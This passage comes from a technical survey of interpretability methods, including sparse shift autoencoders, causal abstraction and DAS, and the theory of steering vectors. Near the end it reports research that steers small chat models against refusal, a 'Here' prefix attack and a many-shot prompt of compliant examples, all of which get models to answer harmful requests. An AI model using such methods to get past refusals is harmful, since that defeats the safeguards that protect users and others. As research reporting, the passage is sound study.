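|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |

The true code averages 2 nonzero entries and the mixed code 2.33, so the mixed code breaks the limit.

The general proof, which Joshi and colleagues take from earlier work by Lachapelle and colleagues, follows the same pattern. Because L is invertible, one can match each learned entry with a different concept that it includes. The entry is nonzero at least whenever that concept changes. If it also includes a second concept, the diversity condition guarantees some pairs in which the second changes and the first doesn't. The entry is nonzero for those pairs too, so the learned code is less sparse than the true one. Only codes that reorder and rescale the concepts are as sparse as the true code.

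If some pairs change both concepts 1 and 2 and the rest change only concept 3, the condition fails, because concept 2 never changes while concept 1 stays fixed. The mixed code now has as many nonzero entries as the true code, two for the first kind of pair and one for the second. Its second decoder column is a₂ − a₁, where a₁ and a₂ are the true steering vectors for concepts 1 and 2, so steering with it would raise concept 2 and lower concept 1. The method still recovers the vector for concept 3 and the plane that contains a₁ and a₂.

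### Where the assumptions are hard to meet

The theorem requires concepts that vary continuously, so it does not cover ones that are simply present or absent. Feature absorption is an example of what can go wrong with these. The features for words that start with L and for the word "lion" satisfy the first half of the diversity condition, because going from "lion" to "lizard" changes only the "lion" feature and going from "cat" to "leaf" changes only the L feature. But suppose the method learns a "lion" entry that also encodes the initial L, and an L entry that is zero for "lion". Going from "lion" to "cat" then changes one entry instead of two, while going from "lion" to "lizard" changes two instead of one. Since most words don't start with L, the absorbed code changes fewer entries on average than the true one when words are paired at random.

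The limit on the number of varying concepts is also hard to meet. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers can form pairs by drawing any two prompts from a data set. But Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two arbitrary encyclopedia sentences might differ in any of far more concepts than that. Pairs of near-identical texts are more likely to meet the limit, but someone has to write them or generate them with a model.

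Nobody knows the right β for real text. Joshi and colleagues choose β by training with several random seeds and looking for settings where the results agree. This is sensible, though different runs can learn the same wrong feature.

### How well the sparse shift autoencoder works

Joshi and colleagues measure identification with the mean correlation coefficient, which is the highest average correlation that can be obtained by pairing each concept with a different learned entry. It equals 1 when the concepts are recovered perfectly up to order and scale. They tested the method on artificial data built to satisfy its assumptions, with ten concepts, up to seven of which changed at once. The method scored 0.99, compared with 0.77 for a baseline without the sparsity constraint.

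For language models, they used the final layer, where the theory best supports linearity. These are some of the scores on Gemma-2-2B, alongside those of GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs, and of a linear probe trained on labels:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Correlated language changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
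| Biographies, labelled by gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method's large gain is on the correlated data, which are occupation names that switch between English and French or English and German. Three kinds of SAE trained from scratch scored 0.50 to 0.55 on these data, no better than GemmaScope. But only one of the two concepts changes in each pair by design, which is the easiest case for the theorem. The gain also nearly disappeared on a second model, Pythia-70M, where the method scored 0.71 and a public SAE scored 0.70.

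Refusal matters more for alignment, and there the method's advantage over GemmaScope is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.04. The probe's score of 0.90 shows that the activations contain the information, but the method mostly failed to recover it. On sycophancy in Pythia, the method scored 0.43, below the public SAE's 0.49. The proof is sound, but these scores suggest that its assumptions fit pairs of translated words much better than they fit refusal.

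The meaning of a score also depends on whether the true concepts are known. When they are unknown, Joshi and colleagues compute the measure between two training runs, so a high score shows that the runs are consistent with each other but doesn't show that either is accurate.

For held-out pairs of texts that differ in one concept, steering vectors from the sparse shift autoencoder generally had higher cosine similarity with the actual change in activation than the baselines' vectors did. An English-to-French vector learned from occupations also worked for household objects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was highest at the last layer and almost as high around layers 13 to 15, where researchers more often steer.

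They also tested the method on text generation. They picked the decoder column that correlated most with gender labels in the biographies, and added it to Gemma's activations while the model continued prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced". Female pronouns became common at a strength of 1, whereas GemmaScope's vector needed a higher strength. This shows that the vector changes gender, but it may also change other things. In one published sample at a strength of 5, a sentence about a physicist continued in Japanese, beginning with the word for "she". Choosing the column also required labels, although the training had not.

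### Better steering with a lower score

Joshi and colleagues found that steering can improve even when the identification score falls. The theory assumes one learned entry per varying concept. When they used more entries than that, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 for English to French, and from 0.93 to 0.69 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the steering vectors became more accurate on every data set. They conclude that the score alone is not enough to compare models, and say it is unclear whether the fall reflects more mixing of concepts.

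Steering can work perfectly even when the correlation score is imperfect, because the score uses the encoder's output while steering uses the decoder's columns. Suppose two learned entries equal c/2 + e and c/2 − e, where c is the true concept and e is unrelated variation, and both decoder columns point along the concept's steering vector. The e terms cancel in the reconstruction, and either column steers perfectly. But if e varies as much as c/2, each entry has a correlation of only 0.71 with the concept, so a researcher would get a less accurate reading of the concept from one entry.

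This shows that the kind of identifiability relevant to steering is the uniqueness of the decoder column, which the mean correlation coefficient measures only indirectly.

### Data filtered by concept

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use filtered data sets instead of pairs. Someone collects a general set of texts, then selects those with roughly a given level of a concept. Suppose a text's hidden representation is z, and its formality is a·z. If the filter targets level b with Gaussian error of variance σ², the density of the filtered texts is proportional to

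p(z) exp(−(a·z − b)²/2σ²),

where p(z) is the density before filtering. For two data sets filtered at levels b₁ and b₂, p(z) and the squared term cancel in the log ratio of the densities:

log p₁(z) − log p₂(z) = ((b₁ − b₂)/σ²) a·z + constant.

A classifier that can tell the two data sets apart therefore measures formality, up to scale and an additive constant. Any other model that fits the data must give the same measurement, even if the map from z to text is highly nonlinear.

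Unlike a difference of means, this method also works when formal texts tend to be longer. The density ratio doesn't depend on length, because the filter is equally likely to keep long and short texts of the same formality. But the filter must select on formality alone. If labelers partly mistake length for formality, the method will identify a mixture of the two.

For n concepts, the theorem needs the general data set and at least n + 1 filtered ones, at suitably varied levels. For any two concepts, some data set must filter on the first but not on the second. In an example from Rajendran and colleagues, seven data sets are enough for five concepts in a representation with 1,000 dimensions, whereas most methods that recover the entire representation need about 1,000 data sets. In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, their method's mean correlation coefficients ranged from 0.86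 to 0.98.

The theorem identifies how to measure the five concepts but doesn't cover the other 995 dimensions, so it doesn't single out one displacement for steering. Infinitely many displacements raise formality by one and leave the other four concepts fixed, and they may differ in their other effects. Rajendran and colleagues argue that a difference of means over varied pairs is a good choice because the unrelated differences average out. This again requires the assumption that nothing else differs systematically between the two sides of the pairs.

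Their experiment on LLaMA-7B tests steering rather than the theorem, because it assumes that the model already represents truthfulness linearly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA was 25.7% without steering, 28.8% with a fixed difference-of-means vector, and 29.5% when training pairs that resembled the current question got more weight. The best result therefore came from a direction that changes with the input, but it was only 0.7 points better than the fixed vector and disturbed the model's output probabilities more.

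### Interventions on concepts

Much recent work in causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causes from data, assumes interventions that set a hidden variable directly, rather than filtering existing texts. Setting a variable directly breaks correlations that filtering leaves in place, but one intervention is seldom enough. Suppose each unit of formality adds two units of length. Setting formality one unit higher then changes the activation by a₁ + 2a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the steering vectors for formality and length. A second intervention that changes only length reveals a₂, and subtracting 2a₂ from the first change gives a₁. Identifiability results based on such interventions therefore typically require about one intervention for each hidden variable.

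Intervening on a concept is difficult in language models. Adding a vector to an activation counts as an intervention on formality only if the vector is already the right one. A researcher can instead ask a person or another model to rewrite a text more formally, but the rewrite will probably change other things too. Joshi and colleagues designed their method for this kind of data, where interventions change several unknown concepts at once.

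### Concepts that explain a behaviour

All these methods can recover a concept that the model encodes but never uses. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, look only for concepts that account for a chosen behaviour. In their running example, a model predicts from a biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters. For accountants and other middle earners, it predicts yes more often for men than for women. The biographies therefore fall into four groups for which the model behaves differently, and two concepts, occupation and gender, explain the differences.

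The method first trains a small layer on top of the model's final activations to predict the behaviour group, with the log-odds linear in the layer's outputs. This recovers the concepts up to a linear mixture and a constant. Goyal and colleagues then assume that for every concept there are two groups where changing that concept, but no other single concept, can turn one behaviour into the other. Gender is that concept for the two middle groups. They remove the mixing with a second training objective, based on finding pairs of examples whose codes differ in a single entry. On artificial data with two or three concepts, the method's mean correlation coefficients were 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for versions without this constraint.

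The assumption can fail for ordinary behaviour. For example, if a model refuses only requests that are both harmful and detailed, removing either the harm or the detail makes it comply, so neither concept in particular has to change. Goyal and colleagues applied their method to refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, sorting prompts into three groups by the probability of refusal and learning two concepts. They say the assumption can't be verified here because the true concepts are unknown.

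The method maps an activation to two numbers, and many different edits to the activation would change those numbers in the same way. As Joshi and colleagues point out, the method therefore doesn't provide steering vectors.

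## Causal abstraction and the choice of alignment map

Causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis about how a model uses concepts, whereas the methods described so far find concepts in the activations first and leave their use for later. A researcher writes down an algorithm the model might be running, including its intermediate variables, and tests whether edits to the network have the same effects as edits to the algorithm. If they do, the researcher knows which part of an activation carries each variable and can try to steer a variable by changing that part.

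### An interchange intervention by hand

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The input is four objects, and the answer is yes if

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄),

meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first computes P, whether the first pair matches, and Q, whether the second pair matches. It then answers yes if P = Q.

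Interchange interventions, the activation patches described earlier, work on algorithms too. The researcher runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another, the source. Let each object be 0 or 1:

| Run | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | true | false | no |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | false | true | no |
| Base with P from the source | false | false | yes |

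Neither input gives "yes" by itself, so a network that answers "yes" after the matching edit can't have copied its answer from either run.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network for the task that is easy to check by hand. Its first hidden layer is

h = (max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)).

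The later layers use only the sums a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, and the network answers yes if

|a − b| − 0.99(max(0, a) + max(0, b)) ≤ 0.

The first two entries of h stand for P, which is true when they are equal. On the base, h = (0, 0, 1, 0), so a = 0, b = 1 and the left side is 0.01, and the network outputs no. On the source, h = (1, 0, 0, 0). Copying the source's first two entries into the base gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Then a and b are both 1 and the left side is −1.98, so the network outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts.

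The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every such test succeeds. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) states the condition formally. Let τ translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate edits to the network into edits to the algorithm. Then for every permitted edit i,

τ(network run with edit i) = algorithm run with edit ω(i).

The alignment map translates activations into variables. In this example it groups neurons, but it can be far more complicated. Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

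### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the input rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs true if their activations add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives the activations (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28).

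Suppose a researcher wants to make p true on the input (0, 1). Copying the first neuron from the run on (1, 1) gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs no, although "p and q" is now true in the algorithm. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the two activations become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate and restoring the rotation then gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, so the network correctly outputs yes. The network implements the algorithm, but a researcher who tested only single neurons would have missed it.

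Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from data. It repeats four steps while the network's own weights stay fixed:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects them.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to the chosen variable from the source to the base.
3. Multiply by the inverse of R and run the remaining layers.
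4. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's.

The researcher has to choose how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS that learns this number too. With one coordinate, the method is closely related to steering. If u is the corresponding row of R, the edit is

h → h + (u·h_source − u·h)u,

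which adds a multiple of u, as steering does, but with a strength that depends on both inputs.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality and found a rotation with 100% interchange intervention accuracy for P and Q. They also reached 100% with a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another that differed from it by one word. The algorithm's variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then found that the part of the activation aligned with this variable held the identities of the two words separately, not the relation between them, so perfect accuracy didn't show that the model had computed entailment at that point. In the equality network, by contrast, they could not break P and Q down into representations of the individual objects.

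### How a map can supply the computation

The definition of causal abstraction allows alignment maps more complicated than a rotation. To show what such maps can do, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that stores P but never uses it. The circuit computes the final answer directly from the four objects.

Suppose a new variable Q′ is true when P equals the stored answer, counting yes as true and no as false. The correct answer is whether P equals Q, so Q′ has the same value as Q on every input. In the base from before, P is true and the answer is no, so Q′ is false. Under this map, making P false while holding Q′ fixed requires stored values for which both are false. The only such pair is P false and the answer yes. The circuit then outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts, but only because the edit overwrote the answer. Changing the stored P alone would not have changed the output.

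Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something like this is almost always possible. They allow the alignment map to be any invertible function of each layer's activations, and make five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** One can number the possible inputs, as with finite strings of text.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
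- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- **A working network.** The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, if the interventions use values taken from real inputs. For hierarchical equality, this includes an algorithm that stores only x₁ and then computes the answer in one step.

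The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so the map can write the value of the algorithm's variable into one coordinate and record the input in the others. An interchange intervention then creates a combination that no input produces, such as the record of one input with another input's value of P. The network's normal operation doesn't determine which activation this combination should stand for, so the map can translate it into any activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

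Such a map is essentially a lookup table. When each object is 0 or 1, hierarchical equality has 16 inputs, and reversing P on each creates 16 new combinations. Whoever builds the map must choose a suitable activation for each combination, knowing exactly how the network will respond. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others.

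### Near-perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training can find such maps. In small networks that solved hierarchical equality with over 99% accuracy, they compared maps that select neurons, linear maps like those in DAS, and nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks. Accuracy for P and Q fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. Whether the network appears to have finished using these variables by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map.

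The most flexible map also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. But for the algorithm that stores only x₁, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small to reach perfect accuracy.

The team repeated the test on language models, using indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the name using one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the Pythia models tested, those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million never did. With random weights, models of every size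 aligned perfectly with the algorithm, and the two smallest aligned less well after training.

These random models still can't do the task. Without a coordinate swap, applying the map and then its inverse returns the original activation, so the model's answers don't change. Correct answers appear only after a swap, when the map determines which activation the later layers receive. The ability to solve the task must therefore come largely from the map.

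For the largest model, accuracy depended heavily on the map's flexibility. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including the start. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only when training was complete.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, they will find every algorithm in every network. There is no agreed rule for choosing a restriction between these extremes.

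### Many explanations even with simple maps

Restricting the map doesn't make the explanation unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers only chose which neurons stood for a variable and which of their values counted as 0 or 1, without rotating or distorting the activations.

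They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, as causal abstraction does, by starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". An experimenter who believed the network used the first would expect to find a variable for "a or b" and might try to steer it, but the second algorithm has no such variable. They tested two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

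As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. If one layer computes a value and the next passes it on, a researcher can correctly find the same variable in both layers, though Méloux and colleagues count these as different explanations. XOR also has only four input combinations, which gives an experimenter few chances to tell two algorithms apart. When the team trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. Language models perform far more tasks, so their explanations might be more constrained.

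The ambiguity also appears beyond the tiny data set. The team trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why it would.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters, since several explanations can be equally useful for predicting or controlling a model. This position is reasonable for an engineer who only needs a working edit, but it doesn't support the claim that the edited variable is the one the model computes.

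### What counts as a good alignment

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps, so whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps the researcher allows. If the researcher allows every map, the claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining much. They point out that a map chosen without restriction still gives full control over the cases it covers, since it specifies which edit will produce which answer. But we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases.

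Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child is comparing P with Q and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, they should also solve the task with arrows. A lookup table for shapes and faces doesn't cover arrows. Sutter and colleagues ran this kind of test on the name task. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low on test prompts whose names differed from those in the training prompts. The maps had generalised well to new prompts with familiar names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

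Alignments that pass such tests can be useful. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and then predicted the models' behavior on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that could tell whether a price lay between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead.

One plausible reason to allow only linear maps is that a later layer can read a linearly encoded variable with a single matrix multiplication. The Pythia results also seem to favour linear encoding, since linear maps' accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely than nonlinear maps' accuracy did. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this inference formally, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task. Linear maps can also miss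 real variables. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, though some variables, such as days of the week, need more than one dimension.

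Another check is to fit the same kind of map to a network with the same architecture and random weights. The nonlinear maps fail this check on Pythia, where they score as well on random models as on trained ones. For the small equality networks, a nonlinear score of 85% would mean little, since random weights gave over 80%. This check measures how much of the score comes from the map, but it can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network and not the random one.

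Geiger, Harding and Icard also ask when part of a network represents a property, using three conditions from Harding's earlier work. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. In the circuit that stores P without using it, the stored value meets the first condition but not the second. However, the complicated edit that changes P and the answer together has the right effect on the output, so it would count as use if the researcher allowed every map. The second condition is therefore informative only if the researcher first limits which edits count.

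The third condition shows why the highest accuracy isn't always the best target. Suppose a network mistakes one pair of different objects for a match and so answers wrongly. The simple algorithm would then score slightly below 100%. A researcher could reach 100% by adding an exception for that pair to the definition of P, but P would then no longer mean that the pair matches, and nobody could describe the network's answer as a mistake about matching. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more despite its lower score.

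Other researchers have proposed stricter tests. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving each variable a separate group of network components, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and editing several variables at once. It acknowledges that these measures reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) propose that each step of the algorithm should match a specific part of the network, in addition to the outputs matching after interventions. They leave open how often real examples meet this standard.

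Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without choosing an algorithm. Their method creates variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, then checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than the other model's. A score near 1 means the models are indistinguishable by this comparison. On indirect object identification, the average score was at least 0.73 within each of the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the method measures resemblance with linear maps, so it relies on the same assumption about how models encode information.

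### When a block of coordinates keeps its meaning

A variable often occupies several coordinates, as P does in the hand-built network. Some methods can identify such a block without determining the coordinates inside it, a property called block identifiability. Two training runs might then learn the same block but encode its contents with different numbers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) examines whether editing the block has the same meaning in both runs.

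The proof starts from an exact causal abstraction in which each of the algorithm's variables depends on one block of coordinates. It shows that an invertible change of coordinates preserves all abstractions built on those blocks only if it transforms each block separately and then, at most, rearranges the coordinates. The researcher must also keep track of where each block has moved. The transformation within a block can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

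Their counterexample shows what goes wrong when a transformation mixes blocks. Let x₁ and x₂ be two bits, each in its own block, and define new coordinates

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₂ = x₂.

Setting x₁ to 0 now means making y₁ equal to y₂. No fixed value of y₁ does this for every input, and reading x₁ requires both y₁ and y₂. The circuit that never used P had the same problem, because the map computed Q′ from both P and the stored answer.

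The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every abstraction, so some mixing can still preserve a particular one. For example, if a variable is x₁ XOR x₂, XORing a third bit into both x₁ and x₂ leaves the variable unchanged because the two copies of the third bit cancel. But a researcher would need to know the variable in advance to rely on this.

Zaghw and colleagues conclude that complete blocks, not their internal coordinates, are the stable units for intervention. The researcher must still choose an edit, because many settings of a block can give the variable the same value. In the hand-built network, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean that the first pair doesn't match. The algorithm treats them as identical, so the researcher needs another rule, such as choosing the setting closest to the current one.

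They tested this rule on artificial data with two concepts. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, and kept the four that reconstructed the data well. When they translated edits from the reference model to these four, the normalised squared error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.007 for the same edits in the reference model. This shows that edits can carry over between separately trained models under favourable conditions. Here, the autoencoders' structure matched the way they had generated the data, and they used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts. The theorem also assumes that the blocks and the abstraction are given, so a researcher can't use it to find where Llama represents formality.

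### Steering one variable

A linear map has much less freedom than a lookup table, so a high score on new inputs is better evidence that the network carries the variable. It still doesn't determine which vector to add. In the hand-built network, the later layers use the first two entries only through their sum, a. A researcher can take a as the coordinate for P, but an invertible map of the two entries needs a second coordinate as well. That choice determines the direction in which an edit to a moves the activation:

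| Second coordinate | Change in (h₁, h₂) when a rises by 1 |
|---|---|
| h₂ | (1, 0) |
| h₁ | (0, 1) |
| h₁ − h₂ | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 4h₁ + 5h₂ | (5, −4) |

All four maps are linear and give 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Their vectors differ only by multiples of (1, −1), a direction that doesn't affect the later layers' output on any input. This network therefore has the shared null direction that Venkatesh and Kurapath assume for language models.

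If the researcher assigns one coordinate to P, DAS selects (0.5, 0.5), because an orthogonal matrix must read and change a variable along the same direction. This follows from using the ordinary dot product, which the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer. A researcher who assigns both coordinates to P avoids choosing a direction, but gets a two-dimensional block instead of a steering vector.

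Even a correct vector may not do what an interchange intervention does. The intervention sets a variable to a value, whereas additive steering shifts it from wherever it was. Suppose a user wants the network to treat the first pair as matching, and adds (−1, 0) to the first two entries:

| Input | Original answer | Answer if the first pair matched | Answer after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | no | yes | yes |
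| (0, 1, 0, 0) | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | yes | yes | no |

On the last input the first pair already matches, so steering lowers a from 0 to −1 and the network gives the wrong answer. No choice of α fixes this, because the first two inputs need a to fall by 1 and the last needs it to stay the same. To set a to a target value t, the edit has to depend on the input:

(h₁, h₂) → (h₁, h₂) + (t − a)v,

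where v is any of the four vectors in the table of maps. With t = 0, this gives the right answer on all three inputs. If v = (0.5, 0.5), it is the same as directional ablation.

High interchange intervention accuracy is therefore better support for setting a variable than for adding a constant vector. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network could produce the edited activation. With v = (0.5, 0.5), the edit turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), although neither entry is ever negative on a real input. This network happens to handle the negative value correctly, but a language model might respond to such an activation in ways it never does on real text.

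## Whether steered activations resemble natural ones

An edit can produce the expected answer through a part of the network that is never active on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a small network whose activations have four entries. It computes three units,

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),

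u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5),

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄),

and answers A if their sum is above zero and B otherwise. The network has two natural activations for each answer, meaning activations that it produces on real inputs without any edit. The difference of means is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First A input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Second A input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
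| First B input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B input plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B input plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

Steering changes both B answers to A. On the first input, the answer changes only through u₃, which is zero on all four natural inputs, so we learn nothing from that change about how the network normally produces A.

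The same edit can have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, whose score rises with a number c supplied by the rest of the input. Without the edit, the first B input gives C only when c is above 1.25, but adding v lowers that threshold to 0.75. An experimenter who tested only values of c below 0.75 would miss this change.

### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

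Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely (with probability one) creates an activation that no prompt produces. Their argument has three steps:

1. **Prompts are countable.** One can number all finite strings of tokens, so the natural activations are a countable set of points in a continuous space.
2. **Different prompts give different activations.** This result comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), by Nikolaou and colleagues. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility, so random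 initial weights almost surely separate them. A finite number of training steps preserves this.
3. **Steered activations match none of them.** The distance between one prompt's steered activation and another prompt's natural activation is also analytic in the weights, so the same reasoning applies.

For a fixed text, adding a steering vector v drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely produces an activation that matches no natural one. The sum h + v equals a natural activation h′ only if v = h′ − h, and there are only countably many such differences.

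Difference-of-means vectors need the third step because they are built from natural activations. With one prompt on each side, v = h⁺ − h⁻, and adding v to h⁻ gives exactly h⁺. The theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two prompts in each set, with varied lengths and tokens. A researcher can also force a match at one position by choosing v = h′ − h, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the same vector almost surely does not produce a match at the next position.

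### Searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They steered against refusal on ten harmful requests and towards an "evil" persona on ten ordinary questions. They mainly used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next. SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models, but on steered activations it failed at the first token every time.

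The first activation depends only on the first token, so this failure rules out every prompt whose positions line up with the steered text's. The distances appear only in graphs. For Llama, a natural activation is at a distance of about 0 from its best match, while the axis on the graph of distances at different steering strengths runs to about 15.

When the team accepted the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. A steered activation was therefore usually closer to the original activation than to the activation for any other token. Its distance from the original is |α| times the length of the steering vector v, so the search mostly measured that length.

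A longer prompt might still produce activations that match the steered ones at later positions. To test this, the team put up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers in front of the test request. With 32 or more examples, Llama began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. In another test, Llama copied a steered reply word for word, and its activations still did not match.

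These last two results show that a model can behave similarly with quite different activations. Mishra and colleagues sometimes write as though they had shown that no prompt could reproduce steered *behaviour*, which is more than they prove. Their own "Here" attack, which forces the reply to begin with that word, is close to a counterexample, although it controls the start of the reply as well as the prompt. It raised the rate at which Llama-3.2-1B complied with harmful requests from 16% to 96%, compared with 98% for steering. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends injectivity to output distributions, so two different prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities, but they can still lead to the same text.

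### Why an exact match is the wrong test

The theorem can't be used to distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones. A random edit of length 0.000000001 would have practically no effect on the output, and one of length 1,000 would probably produce gibberish, but under the theorem neither edited activation has a matching prompt.

It also has more to do with text being discrete than with how the network works. Nikolaou and colleagues contrast their result with one by Jiang and Haghtalab, who showed that the building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective. This means that for any output vector, some input vector makes the block produce it, though real tokens might not produce that input vector.

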